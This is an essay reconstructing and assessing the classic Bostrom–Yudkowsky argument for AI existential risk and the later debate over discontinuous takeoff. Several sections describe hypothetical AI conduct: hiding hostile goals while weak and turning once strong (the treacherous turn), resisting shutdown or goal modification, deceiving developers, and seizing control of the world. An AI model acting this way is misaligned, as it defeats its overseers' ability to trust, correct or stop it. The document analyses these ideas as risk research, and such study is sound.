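# Tom Adamczewski's reconstruction of the Bostrom and Yudkowsky argument for AI risk

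## The argument as Bostrom and Yudkowsky made it, 2008 to 2014

In 2019 Tom Adamczewski, then at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published the essay *A shift in arguments for AI risk*. He compared newer arguments for treating advanced artificial intelligence as a serious danger with the case Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky had made up to 2014, and concluded that the older case depends heavily on a sudden jump in AI capability. This section presents the older case in Bostrom and Yudkowsky's own terms so that readers can judge his conclusion.

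Bostrom is a philosopher who founded and directed the Future of Humanity Institute. Yudkowsky is an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. They wrote separately and with different emphases, but their arguments fit together into what can be called the classic argument. In this argument, someone builds an AI about as capable as a human. The AI quickly develops abilities far beyond the human range, a transition known as the takeoff, and leaves everyone else behind. Its goals are not the ones its makers intended, and it takes control of the world to pursue them. The problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend is now called the alignment problem. Yudkowsky called a solution "Friendly AI".

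### What a superintelligent machine would be after

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued for the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. He used "intelligence" narrowly, to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. A machine could be very skilled in this sense and devote itself to counting the grains of sand on Boracay. Bostrom concluded that nothing justifies the common assumption that a very intelligent machine would be wise, or at least recognizably human in its concerns.

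One objection to the orthogonality thesis is that a sufficiently clever mind would discover what is worth doing and then do it. If David Hume was right that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire, the discovery alone would not change what the mind does. But the thesis doesn't depend on Hume, since an agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override its moral beliefs, or might plan superbly while lacking whatever faculty moral insight requires. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. Such a man may be irrational, but he could still plan flawlessly, and an agent's power over the world comes from its planning.

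Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, preferred to argue by construction. Suppose a system can answer the purely factual question of how many paperclips each action would lead to. If it is connected to motors that carry out whichever action it predicts will lead to the most paperclips, the result is a paperclip-seeking agent exactly as competent as the system's answers are accurate.

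All this establishes a possibility without showing how likely it is. Bostrom acknowledges that most combinations of goal and intelligence are logically possible, but that this leaves open how hard it would be to give a machine any particular goal. To argue for likelihood, he needs a further claim, which he makes only briefly, that a machine devoted to calculating the digits of pi is probably easier to build than one with human values. Yudkowsky explains more fully why, arguing that human values contain so much information that no short instruction, such as "make humans happy", can capture them. Capturing most of that information may be worth little, just as dialling nine-tenths of a phone number correctly does not reach somebody 90% similar to the person one wanted.

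At the first conference on artificial general intelligence, in 2008, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro took up the question of whether an AI with an odd goal might still be harmless. In *The basic AI drives* (2008), he argued that almost all advanced systems will tend to protect their goals from modification, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources. His example in *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009) was a chess-playing robot that cares only about chess and has no greed or fear programmed into it. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms, and *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds that it would benefit from money for chess books and tutors. It therefore develops subgoals of getting more of both. Spare copies of itself in scattered places would help guard against damage.

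Bostrom turned this idea into the instrumental convergence thesis, which says that agents with very different final goals would seek similar means, because those means raise the chances of achieving almost any goal. He lists survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Giving the machine a modest goal does not obviously help. An agent told to make 32 paperclips could finish them and then go on acquiring resources to keep checking that there really were 32. Each check is less useful than the one before, but the agent has no reason to stop as long as it has nothing better to do.

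Bostrom concluded that an AI would seek resources without limit only for the case of a "singleton", an agent with no significant rivals and so able to set policy for the whole world. For agents that face others of similar power, he wrote, strategic considerations complicate matters "in ways that we do not currently fully comprehend". The two theses about goals therefore lead to catastrophe only if there is also an agent that nobody can restrain. In the classic argument, the takeoff produces that agent.

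### How fast the takeoff would be

Chapter 4 of Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, treats the speed of the takeoff with a single equation, which *Superintelligence 6*, a page from an online reading group on the book, also sets out:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

or dI/dt = O/R. Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to it, and is high when a great deal of work buys only a small improvement.

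Bostrom expects optimization power to rise in two stages. First, a system approaching human level attracts interest, so people put more money and talent into improving it. Later the system becomes good enough to improve itself, and past a point he calls the crossover, most of the improvement comes from its own efforts. From then on, each gain in intelligence adds to the effort behind the next.

Whether this feedback loop produces a steady climb or an explosion depends on how recalcitrance changes as intelligence rises. Suppose that optimization power is proportional to intelligence, O = cI. If recalcitrance stays constant, then dI/dt = (c/R)I and intelligence grows exponentially, with a fixed doubling time. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, R = kI, the two effects cancel and growth is linear. If recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, R = k/I, then dI/dt = (c/k)I² and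 intelligence goes to infinity in a finite time, though no physical system would follow that curve to the end.

Bostrom gives several reasons why recalcitrance, the difficulty of making a system more intelligent, could fall, at least for a time. When someone writes the right software, the world may already have many computers that can run it. A machine that reads with human understanding but far faster could quickly absorb much of the internet. And if the field is missing only one insight, finding it might let a system leap from below human level to far above it.

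Bostrom distinguishes three speeds of takeoff. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. He cannot rule out a slow takeoff, but his reasoning favors the two faster kinds.

The equation is more useful for organizing the question than for answering it, because the book gives no unit for measuring intelligence and no estimate of either quantity. In the comments on *Superintelligence 6*, one reader objected that spare hardware and unread text are one-off gains, which developers would probably have used up on the way to human level. For example, a machine that reads very fast would presumably have read most of the internet while it was learning to read. If the objection is right, the case for a fast takeoff has to rest on optimization power, and on one project growing until its own contribution rivals that of the entire outside world.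 The same reader thought that claim was ambitious and that the chapter gave it little support.

### Why one system would pull ahead

A fast takeoff could still advance every project at once, so speed alone does not determine how many AIs become dominant. Yudkowsky argued that the takeoff would be local, meaning that it would happen inside one project or system and leave the rest of the world behind. He made the case at length in late 2008, in blog posts exchanged with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who expected improvements to spread through trade and imitation. The posts are collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013).

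Yudkowsky started from recursion. Throughout history, human brains of roughly constant design have worked on a growing pool of knowledge, and the returns have been very roughly exponential. If an AI could rewrite its own algorithms, the design would no longer be constant. He compared this change to reinvesting the returns on a bond. An investor who holds a fixed sum in bonds earns returns that grow linearly, y = mt, while one who reinvests the returns earns compound interest, y = e^(mt). Self-improvement would apply the same step to a process that is already exponential. Yudkowsky expected the process either to peter out or to explode, because a smooth course in between would require a law of diminishing returns of exactly the right shape.

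Five years later Yudkowsky explained the same idea with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. A reactor's behavior depends on k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. Below 1 the reaction dies away, and above 1 it grows. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes because a small share of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. For an AI, the analogous number is how much further improvement each improvement leads to. If it is well below 1, AI research stalls. If it is slightly above 1, AI speeds up the whole economy along with itself. If it is far above 1 and the returns come quickly, one system improves far beyond the rest. Yudkowsky meant the reactor as an illustration, not as evidence.

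Yudkowsky used human evolution as evidence. By his figure, humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA, and their lines parted only a few million years ago. The human brain is roughly four times the size of a chimpanzee's, yet humans have been to the Moon. The later steps in human evolution also did not take vastly longer than the earlier ones. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens*, for example, did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. An AI might also expand much more easily than a brain. Hominid brains grew about fivefold in five million years, whereas Yudkowsky suggested in the debate that a successful program might spread onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes.

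The comparison also supports the argument for locality. Hominids pulled further ahead of chimpanzees because the genes that improved hominid brains could not cross into the chimpanzee population. Countries seldom diverge like this, since knowledge crosses borders and a poor country can import what a rich one has worked out. Yudkowsky thought AI projects would behave more like species than like countries. AI systems at the time differed so much in design that one could hardly use what another had learned, and it was easier for each to start again from the raw data. His main reason, though, was that if the returns on self-improvement are large enough, the leader will have finished before the runner-up finds the same trick, however freely the two share their work.

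In the debate, Yudkowsky himself called the gap between chimpanzees and humans only a light suggestion of what to expect from software. Many adaptations can accumulate in a few million years, so the gap may have come from a long series of changes rather than one final change. He later added that much of human achievement comes from large populations and from language, which lets people build on each other's knowledge. Perhaps that was a threshold that a species crosses once, with no comparable gain beyond it. Yudkowsky found it hard to believe that every such threshold had already been crossed, but this intuition is based on a single case.

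By 2013, Hanson's arguments had helped persuade Yudkowsky that a global takeoff was "not completely unthinkable", as had the fact that chess programs improved faster once programmers shared their code. He did not expect such a takeoff to be safe, because biological humans could not install the improvements that AIs traded among themselves. They would be left out of the boom, like a country closed to foreign investment.

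### From a lead to control of the world

The winner of a local takeoff would hold what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it take complete control of the world. Whether a takeoff produces one depends on how fast it is relative to the gap between competitors. Yudkowsky imagines a rival only seven days behind. A week's lead matters little in most industries, but if the leader's abilities shoot up during that week, say because it learns to design proteins and uses them to build molecular machinery, it can shut down or confine any competitor. Bostrom reasons similarly in chapter 5. A takeoff lasting days would probably be over before a second project had begun its own, while one lasting decades would leave time for several to keep pace.

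Bostrom argues that a long record of good behavior in confinement would not show that an AI is safe to release. An AI that understood its position would see that if it openly defied its makers, they might switch it off or change its goals. It would therefore have reason to cooperate while it was weak, whatever its goals were, so a hostile AI and a benign one would behave the same way during testing. The hostile AI would act on its real goals once it was strong enough to succeed. Bostrom calls this pattern the treacherous turn. Earlier experience might make matters worse, because smarter machines could really have been safer for years, and people would have learned to trust that trend by the time it reversed.

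The treacherous turn can happen without a long deception. In one of Bostrom's cases, an AI with the goal of pleasing its sponsor becomes clever enough to see that the best way to do this is to turn the sponsor into a "grinning idiot". It can go ahead if it has a decisive strategic advantage, and otherwise it may hide the idea until nobody can resist. Either way, its earlier good behaviour was no guide to what it would do later. The reasoning is hard to refute, which is partly a weakness, because anyone who fully accepts it can no longer count a capable AI's good behaviour as evidence of good goals.

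Chapter 8 of *Superintelligence*, "Is the default outcome doom?", combines these claims. The first superintelligence may gain a decisive strategic advantage, which would let it shape the future of life on Earth. The orthogonality thesis implies that its goals cannot be assumed to include human welfare or anything else people value. The instrumental convergence thesis implies that most of the goals it might have would give it reasons to gather resources without limit and remove possible threats. Humans might be a threat, and they also depend on land, energy and materials that the AI could put to other uses. In Yudkowsky's words, "you are made of atoms that it can use for something else". Human extinction could follow quickly, even if the AI did not hate humans.

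Bostrom words each step cautiously. The first superintelligence *may* gain control, and one *cannot assume* that its goals are humane. These claims put the burden of proof on anyone who expects things to go well by default, but they do not establish how likely disaster is. He also does not treat a single winner as certain. A later chapter of *Superintelligence* considers multipolar outcomes, in which many powerful AIs coexist. The dangers there come mostly from competition. Human wages could fall below subsistence level, and one power might still take over later.

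## What Adamczewski's essay says the argument depends on

Adamczewski wrote the essay in February 2019 at the Governance of AI Programme, a research group within the Future of Humanity Institute. He was about to start a new job and did not expect to have time to revise it, so on 25 May 2019 he published the February text on his blog, Fragile Credences, "despite significant flaws". He thanked a dozen people for help with earlier versions and credited many of the ideas to Ben Garfinkel, a colleague at the institute. This account is based on Adamczewski's extended summary, which Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher he also thanked, posted to the online forum LessWrong.

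Some of the groundwork appears in a talk from the year before, *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (Garfinkel, 2018). Garfinkel described a standard disaster scenario that recurs in Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's writing, in which a single AI system makes a massive jump in capability over a short period, researchers give it a simple goal, and it pursues that goal single-handedly in a way they never intended. He doubted that anyone should expect such jumps. He also warned his audience, members of the effective altruism movement, about "justification drift". If a community's interest in AI stays constant while its reasons keep changing, the interest may partly come from motivated reasoning.

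The talk describes the jump as a common element of the stories people told. Adamczewski goes further and argues that Bostrom's conclusion depends on it.

### The argument in numbered form

According to Adamczewski, *Superintelligence* focuses on the alignment problem, assumes a discontinuity, and concludes that an existential catastrophe is likely. An existential catastrophe is one that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. He contrasts the book with newer arguments that drop one or more of these features.

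A discontinuity is an "assumption" in the sense that the argument depends on it, though Bostrom spent a chapter arguing that a fast or moderate takeoff was more likely than a slow one.

In the list below, the words in quotation marks are Adamczewski's. The rest of the wording, the order and the numbering are a reconstruction.

1. The first superintelligent AI will probably be the product of "a discontinuous jump" in one system's capabilities.
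2. Given such a jump, "a single AI system could gain a 'decisive strategic advantage'".
3. Given such a jump, "the alignment problem cannot be solved through trial and error".
4. Given such a jump, "there is likely to be a 'treacherous turn'".
5. If developers cannot learn from failures, and cannot trust an AI's early good behavior, they will probably not manage to give the first superintelligent AI the goals they intend.
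6. A superintelligent AI with unintended goals would have reason to take control of the world, and would do so if it could.
7. Therefore "existential catastrophe is a likely outcome".

In Adamczewski's reconstruction, the discontinuity gives one AI the power to take over and also helps explain why that AI would still have the wrong goals when it became powerful. An earlier reconstruction of Bostrom, *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), uses speed only to explain the AI's power. In that version, low recalcitrance leads to an intelligence explosion, the explosion leads to a decisive strategic advantage, and the machine's probable misalignment is a separate proposition. A critic who disproved the explosion would therefore leave that version's case for misalignment intact, but in Adamczewski's version would weaken both the case for misalignment and the case that one AI could take over.

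The numbered form also shows that the second premise has to mean that a single system probably *would* gain a decisive strategic advantage if the argument is to conclude that catastrophe is likely. If a system merely *could* gain one, it follows only that catastrophe could happen. Bostrom's chapter on doom says only that the first superintelligence may gain control, so the conclusion Adamczewski attributes to the book is somewhat stronger than that chapter's wording.

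### Pulling ahead of rivals

An AI could be vastly more capable than any human and still lack a decisive strategic advantage, because that advantage depends on how the AI compares with everything that could resist it, including other AIs. A reader drafting a newsletter item about the essay commented on Adamczewski's summary that, to take over, an AI would have to be significantly more powerful than all other existing AI systems. The reader thought this required some sort of discontinuity.

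An invented example shows why the pace matters. Suppose two projects are six months apart and a takeoff consists of ten doublings of capability, which makes a system about a thousand times as capable as it was at the start. If the takeoff lasts two weeks, each doubling takes about a day and a half, and the leader finishes more than five months before its rival starts.

If the same ten doublings take five years, each one takes six months, so the rival is one doubling behind and half as capable when the leader finishes. Being twice as capable as the runner-up might be enough to win a market or even a war, but it is much less likely to be enough against the runner-up, every other project and the world's governments combined. The rival is six months behind in both cases, but that delay spans the entire takeoff in the first case and only a tenth of it in the second.

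The example assumes that capability doubles at a steady rate. The online essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* distinguishes discontinuous progress from progress that is fast but continuous. In the second case, growth may follow a curve that keeps getting steeper, such as a hyperbola, without jumping or switching to a new mode.

Such a curve changes the result. Suppose the thousandfold rise still takes five years but follows a hyperbola, with the rival on the same curve six months behind. Halfway through, the leader is about twice as capable as when it started and only 20% ahead of its rival. At the finish it is about a hundred times ahead, because it makes nearly all of its gains in the last six months. One system can pull away only if it makes a very large gain within the time that separates it from its rivals. A discontinuity would produce that gain, but a steep enough smooth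 curve could too. The five-year takeoff rules out a decisive lead only if growth is also fairly even.

### Learning from mistakes

Adamczewski reasoned that in a gradual scenario AI would stay at each level of capability long enough for people to use systems of that level, see small accidents and correct whatever is wrong. Slower progress would make this easier. He thought that a moderate discontinuity might bring accidents that kill thousands of people, but that only "a very strong discontinuity" would produce a single moment in which an AI causes an existential catastrophe. The argument therefore depends on how large the discontinuity is.

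Trial and error works only if people survive each failure and the repair carries over to the next system. After a large jump in capability, people might not survive the first serious failure, and a repair that worked on a weak system might not work on one a thousand times as capable. When the steps are small, each new system is similar enough to the previous one that the old repair has a reasonable chance of working, and if it doesn't, the damage should be limited.

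So if progress is gradual, people could solve the alignment problem through trial and error, though they might still fail. One commenter on the summary agreed that a slower takeoff would be easier to handle, but wasn't sure how slow it would need to be and was confident only about one lasting 200 years. The commenter imagined accidents getting worse over decades while people argue bitterly about what to do. Some countries ban the research, while others speed it up because they think smarter systems will help with alignment. Eventually, one of the accidents is an existential catastrophe.

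The reader drafting the newsletter item raised a different difficulty. Developers might notice early that an AI's goals are wrong but find this hard to fix. If the AI were "aligned enough" to be useful in the meantime, people would be tempted to keep it running.

These reasons to worry about a gradual scenario concern politics, incentives and the difficulty of the repair. The classic argument relies on a different reason, which is that a discontinuity would leave no chance to attempt a repair. Someone who relies on the gradual reasons has to show that people would fail repeatedly, over years, despite having the evidence. That is harder to establish than a single failure with no warning, though it is not absurd.

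### Catching deception early

The newsletter drafter also commented on the treacherous turn, saying that without a discontinuity, people would presumably see less capable systems fail to hide their misaligned goals or get caught trying to deceive their makers.

The reasoning is that an AI can deceive people successfully only if it understands its situation well enough to see that deception would serve its goals and is skilled enough to get away with it. If capability rises gradually across many systems, some of them will probably have the understanding before they have the skill, and their clumsy attempts would warn everybody else. A system that makes a large jump in capability could skip this stage. It would be too simple to try deception before the jump and too skilled for anyone to catch afterward.

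Gradual progress would make a successful treacherous turn less likely, but not impossible. Developers who catch an AI lying might retrain it until they see no more lies. This could correct its goals or just make it better at lying, and the two results might look the same from the outside. Bostrom also describes an AI that sincerely tries to please its sponsor until it becomes clever enough to think of something terrible. That AI would have told no early lies for anyone to catch, so any warning would have to come from weaker systems that thought of milder versions of the same idea.

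The treacherous turn also depends on an AI's lead over its rivals. If other AIs and governments can always stop a hostile AI, it never gets a chance to turn and may keep cooperating indefinitely.

### Why an AI might be hostile, and whether it could win

Adamczewski does not name or assess the orthogonality thesis or the instrumental convergence thesis in his summary or abstract. In the reconstruction above, the two theses support the sixth premise, that an AI with unintended goals would have reason to take control.

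The two theses explain why an AI might be hostile, whatever the speed of the takeoff. A paperclip-seeking AI would have the same reasons to acquire steel whether it took fifty years or a weekend to develop. Someone who rejects the discontinuity can therefore accept both theses.

But neither thesis shows that the AI would achieve its goals. Omohundro's chess-playing robot has a reason to acquire more computing power. If many other agents are as capable as it is, though, stealing computers would invite retaliation, and its best plan may be to rent them. Bostrom's conclusion about unlimited resource-seeking applied only to a singleton. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini likewise separate the reasons AI systems might seek power from the reasons they might obtain it. In the classic argument, a discontinuity gives an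 AI with a motive to take over the ability to do so.

### How probable a discontinuity has to be

Adamczewski wanted people who work on AI risk to say which arguments actually motivate them. He thought this would help people judge how strong the case for prioritizing AI is and choose what to work on, and that it would prevent misunderstandings with outsiders. The request fits Garfinkel's worry about justification drift, since nobody can tell whether a community's reasons have changed unless its members have stated them.

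Adamczewski described three "stylised attitudes" among longtermists, people who give great weight to the effects of their actions on the far future. The first group prioritizes AI because of arguments that rely on a discontinuity, which they consider probable. Its likelihood is a crux for them, meaning that they would change their priorities if they changed their minds about it. The second group has reasons that do not rely on a discontinuity. The third prioritizes AI merely because a discontinuity is possible. Its likelihood is not a crux for them, because they see no other plausible way to affect the long-term future. He added that many people probably hold some mixture of these views.

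A commenter objected that this leaves out people who think a discontinuity is less than 50% likely, perhaps even very unlikely, but still worth preparing for. These people are not in the third group, because they might well move to another cause if they came to think a discontinuity was even less likely. The commenter had the impression that many people motivated by the classic argument held this view, but did not know how many. The commenter also suggested that Adamczewski might have meant "plausible" where he wrote "probable".

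The objection matters because the overall risk depends on how likely a discontinuity is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an existential catastrophe is 60% likely if there is a discontinuity and impossible otherwise. Catastrophe is then more likely than not only if the probability of a discontinuity is above about 83%. If that probability is 10%, the overall risk is 6%, and the conclusion that catastrophe is likely is false.

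A 6% risk could still be the best thing to work on. Suppose the main alternative is another danger with a 1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that a year's work would reduce either risk by the same proportion. A year spent on AI then does six times as much good, and AI remains the better choice until *d*, the probability of a discontinuity, falls below about 1.7%. For someone who reasons this way, *d* is still a crux, but they would change course only at a value far below 50%.

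The other attitudes correspond to different inputs. If a gradual scenario carries a 2% risk of its own, AI beats the alternative even when *d* is zero, so the discontinuity is no longer a crux. If there is no alternative worth considering, any value of *d* above zero is enough.

The assumption that work would reduce both risks by the same proportion probably favors AI. In a discontinuous scenario, people have to solve the alignment problem before they have seen the systems that matter, so a year's work may achieve less. If it achieved only a tenth as much, *d* would have to be about 17% for AI to be the higher priority.

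Adamczewski gives no value for *d* in his summary. His claim is about how the argument's conclusion depends on its premises, so someone who expects a jump, as Yudkowsky did in 2008, can accept all of it and still hold the classic argument in full. Others have since taken the opposite view of the jump. Google DeepMind, for example, based its safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), on the assumption that progress will be approximately continuous.

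## How the premises were challenged, 2017 to 2020

In his summary, Adamczewski reports that people had begun to give reasons for worrying about AI that do not depend on a discontinuity. He names Paul Christiano, then a researcher at the AI company OpenAI, and Katja Grace, who led the research project AI Impacts. He does not argue there that a discontinuity is unlikely. His summary also leaves out the objections to the discontinuity, the single winner and the two theses about goals, some of which appeared after his essay. Those objections concern whether the premises he identified are true.

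### Sudden emergence

Garfinkel (2020), in *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, distinguished two things that people who predicted a "hard takeoff" often meant at once. The first is the sudden emergence of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking. The wiki entry *Sudden emergence* describes this as a jump from a series of mostly inconsequential systems to extremely capable ones. The second is an explosive aftermath, in which AGI improves very rapidly once it exists, whether or not it emerged suddenly.

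Yudkowsky's comparison of humans with chimpanzees mainly supports the idea that AI could reach human level suddenly, while Bostrom's takeoff equation mainly describes how fast it would improve afterward. This difference affects the steps in Adamczewski's reconstruction that depend on a discontinuity. Developers would have practiced on weaker systems if AI reached human level gradually and then improved rapidly, but one project might still outrun the rest. If AI instead reached human level suddenly and then improved slowly, nobody would have had any practice, but rivals would have time to catch up.

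AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) reviews the reasons to expect a jump. It measures a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate would have produced the same gain. Computer chess, for example, jumped by a little over five years in 2007. Jumps of more than ten years seemed rare across all technologies, so the reviewers started from a very low base rate and asked whether anything about AI should raise it. They found no argument that justified raising it, though they called the question open.

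Their answer to the comparison with chimpanzees is that evolution selected for animals that prospered physically and socially in the short term, and by that standard humans may not have been disproportionately better than earlier hominids. The enormous gap appears in activities such as physics, which evolution was not selecting for. Someone selecting directly for those activities could probably have produced a somewhat worse version of human ability in a chimpanzee-sized brain.

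The reviewers gave a similar answer to the idea that brain size explains the gap, so extra hardware would produce a leap in AI. They argued that if hardware is a cheap way to get large gains, developers will already be using a lot of it by the time they approach human level.

Another argument concerns thresholds, such as a hypothetical bullet speed of 500 meters per second at which a gun becomes a hundred times more useful. AI Impacts replied that gunmakers who foresaw this gain would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. The buyer would get a much better gun at a much higher price, so value for money would hardly jump. This is a good reason to expect smooth economic progress, but value for money may be the wrong measure for the classic argument, because a project that could take over the world would not need to do it cheaply.

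Two years later, the base rate looked higher. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reported on 38 technological trends and found ten events that clearly put a trend more than a century ahead of its previous course. One was the first nuclear weapon. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The nuclear bombs of 1945 were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by the same measure. Grace concluded that large jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not very common.

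A given trend had about a 0.1% chance of a large, clear jump in any year, or roughly 1% per decade, but such jumps accounted for about 14% of all the progress in the data. The 14% figure seems more relevant to a takeoff, which by definition involves a great deal of progress. Both figures are probably too high for technology in general, since the researchers picked many of the trends because they suspected them of containing jumps. The two AI trends in the data, chess and image recognition, had no substantial jumps.

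The count of discontinuities also depends on the curve used to project past growth. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend. But the growth of British warships had been closer to a hyperbola, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. As with the hyperbolic takeoff described earlier, a very large gain need not be a discontinuity.

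Some of Grace's jumps came from smooth progress crossing a threshold. Airplanes had been getting faster for years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because they could not fly that far. In 1919 one could, and it averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Intercontinental missiles caused a similar jump in 1957, and Grace thought that anyone watching rocket speeds could plausibly have predicted it. The ability to seize control of the world might also appear only when the underlying skills cross a threshold, so it would arrive suddenly even if those skills improved gradually.

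### Christiano's slow takeoff

Christiano published the essay *Takeoff speeds* on 24 February 2018, the day after the AI Impacts review came out. He defined a slow takeoff by its effect on the economy, as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. AI Impacts lists this definition alongside Bostrom's. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, compared with the roughly 3% that Christiano took as normal. The transition could still take only a few years, so a takeoff that is slow by his definition may be moderate by Bostrom's.

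Christiano argued that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that already brings almost as much economic growth and military power. Investors have strong reasons to fund it. If a developer can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, it would almost certainly have been worthwhile to raise half as much six months earlier to train one that could only transform it. Superintelligence would then arrive in a world already full of powerful AI, where a decisive strategic advantage is much harder to get. Christiano also agreed with AI Impacts about chimpanzees. Evolution did not select apes for usefulness, whereas AI developers try to make AI useful at every stage.

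Yudkowsky replied point by point in September 2021, in a published discussion with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). He accepted that every powerful AI would have precursors, but denied that nearly the same technology has nearly the same effect. Chimpanzees, he wrote, have at least 95% of the human "brain tech" but less than 10% of the human impact on the environment. He argued that a small gain in skill could completely change an AI's behavior, because an AI that can conceal 95% of what it is doing has reason to wait, while one that can conceal all of it has reason to strike. He also expected regulation to hold back the economic effects of early AI, and his main expectation was that the world economy would grow at an ordinary rate until everyone died.

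He thought the point about evolution's aims missed what the human case shows. Natural selection adds only a few genes at a time. If that was enough to turn something like a chimpanzee into an animal that can build nuclear plants, then, whatever evolution was selecting for, minds can exist in which a small change in design brings a huge range of new abilities.

The reply shows that good precursors do not guarantee a smooth takeoff. It gives less support to the claim that a jump is likely, because developers might build many useful systems before they find a design that causes one. Yudkowsky acknowledged that gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks by many small adjustments, follows a somewhat smoother path than evolution did. A commenter on *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a 2020 essay on the same dispute, thought it mattered whether the change that causes a jump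 is simple. If only complicated changes cause jumps, it is unclear why anyone should expect developers to find them.

Christiano still gave a fast takeoff a probability of about one in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten. If we use that figure as the probability of a discontinuity, and keep the earlier invented figure of a 60% chance that a discontinuity ends in catastrophe, the overall risk is about 20%. This is well short of the classic conclusion that catastrophe is likely.

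### An explosive aftermath

AI Impacts accepted that AI could help improve AI, and that the resulting feedback might look like a discontinuity even if each step were only a little faster than the last. But positive feedback loops are common, and very few grow fast enough and for long enough to dominate the world. AI Impacts wanted a specific reason to think this one would, such as a quantitative model of the relationships involved.

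Sebastian Benthall, of the School of Information at the University of California, Berkeley, looked for reasons it would not. In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, he let recalcitrance rise with intelligence while outside researchers also contributed to the work. That gives

dI/dt = (aI + b) / (kI + m)

where *aI* is the system's own effort, *b* is the effort of the outsiders, and *kI + m* is the recalcitrance. As *I* grows, the constants *b* and *m* matter less and less, and the rate settles at *a/k*. The result is the same linear growth as in the simpler case without outsiders. Recalcitrance might rise in this way because a system makes the easy discoveries first and has to search longer for each new one.

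Benthall then examined prediction, a skill that most other intellectual tasks rely on. He modeled an AI as a Bayesian reasoner, which starts with a prior (its initial probabilities for various hypotheses) and updates it as data come in. He considered four ways the AI might improve. It could calculate its updates more accurately until they were perfect, and faster until it reached the limit of its hardware. It could not improve its prior by reasoning alone, because the prior is whatever it believes before it has learned anything. It could get better data only by interacting with the outside world. Better prediction would therefore mostly require new hardware and new data, which the AI could not obtain just by rewriting itself.

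Benthall said this was "not a decisive" argument against an intelligence explosion. A limit on accuracy does not determine how far below it the first human-level system would be. Bostrom also did not assume that his AI could only rewrite its own code. He expected recalcitrance to fall partly because of spare computers and unread text, the same two resources that Benthall's AI would seek.

A later version of the objection draws on the history of computer chips. From 1971 to 2014, chipmakers kept up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, only by putting in vastly more money and labor. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper *Against the singularity hypothesis* cites an estimate that research productivity fell eighteenfold over the period. It adds that any one slow component, such as storage, could hold back AI as a whole. Yet the doublings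 continued because effort grew about as fast as the difficulty. If AI systems can do research themselves, effort might grow even faster, but the record of human-run research doesn't show whether it would.

Christiano expected AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky replied in 2021 by returning to the reactor analogy, in which a tiny change in the multiplier, from 0.999 to 1.001, turns a reaction that fizzles into one that keeps going. But the growth can still be slow. At 1.001, output takes almost 700 rounds to double, so if one round of AI research took a day, doubling would take nearly two years. A fast takeoff requires a multiplier well above 1 or very short rounds, and the threshold alone doesn't establish either.

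### One winner or many projects

In October 2017 Yudkowsky thought he had new evidence for a local takeoff. The AI lab DeepMind had built AlphaGo Zero, a program that became superhuman at the board game Go after three days of playing against itself. *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (Yudkowsky 2017) responds to Hanson's view that AI would depend on accumulated human knowledge and on parts from many specialized companies, so that no single lab could pull far ahead. AlphaGo Zero used no human games and had a simpler design than its predecessors, yet it was the strongest version. In about two years, Go programs had gone from posing no threat to professionals to playing far better than them, without redesigning themselves.

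Hanson replied that computer science had long had simple, general tools with superhuman abilities, such as methods for sorting lists. Solving practical problems still required complicated combinations of these tools, and most of the work was managing that complexity. For him, the question was whether one small system could outdo the rest of the world combined on tasks as varied as those of the whole economy. He argued that finding another powerful tool did not show that it was the last one needed. He granted that it would be hard to prove either view wrong.

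AlphaGo Zero counts against the part of Hanson's view that concerns human knowledge, since centuries of Go theory turned out to be unnecessary. It is much weaker evidence for a local takeoff. Go has exact rules, so a program can generate as much practice as it likes, whereas a business or an army has to learn from slow and expensive experience. Yudkowsky anticipated this objection. He answered that people had needed centuries to learn Go even though they knew the rules, and that anyone who relied on the world being hard to learn should write that assumption down and watch for evidence against it.

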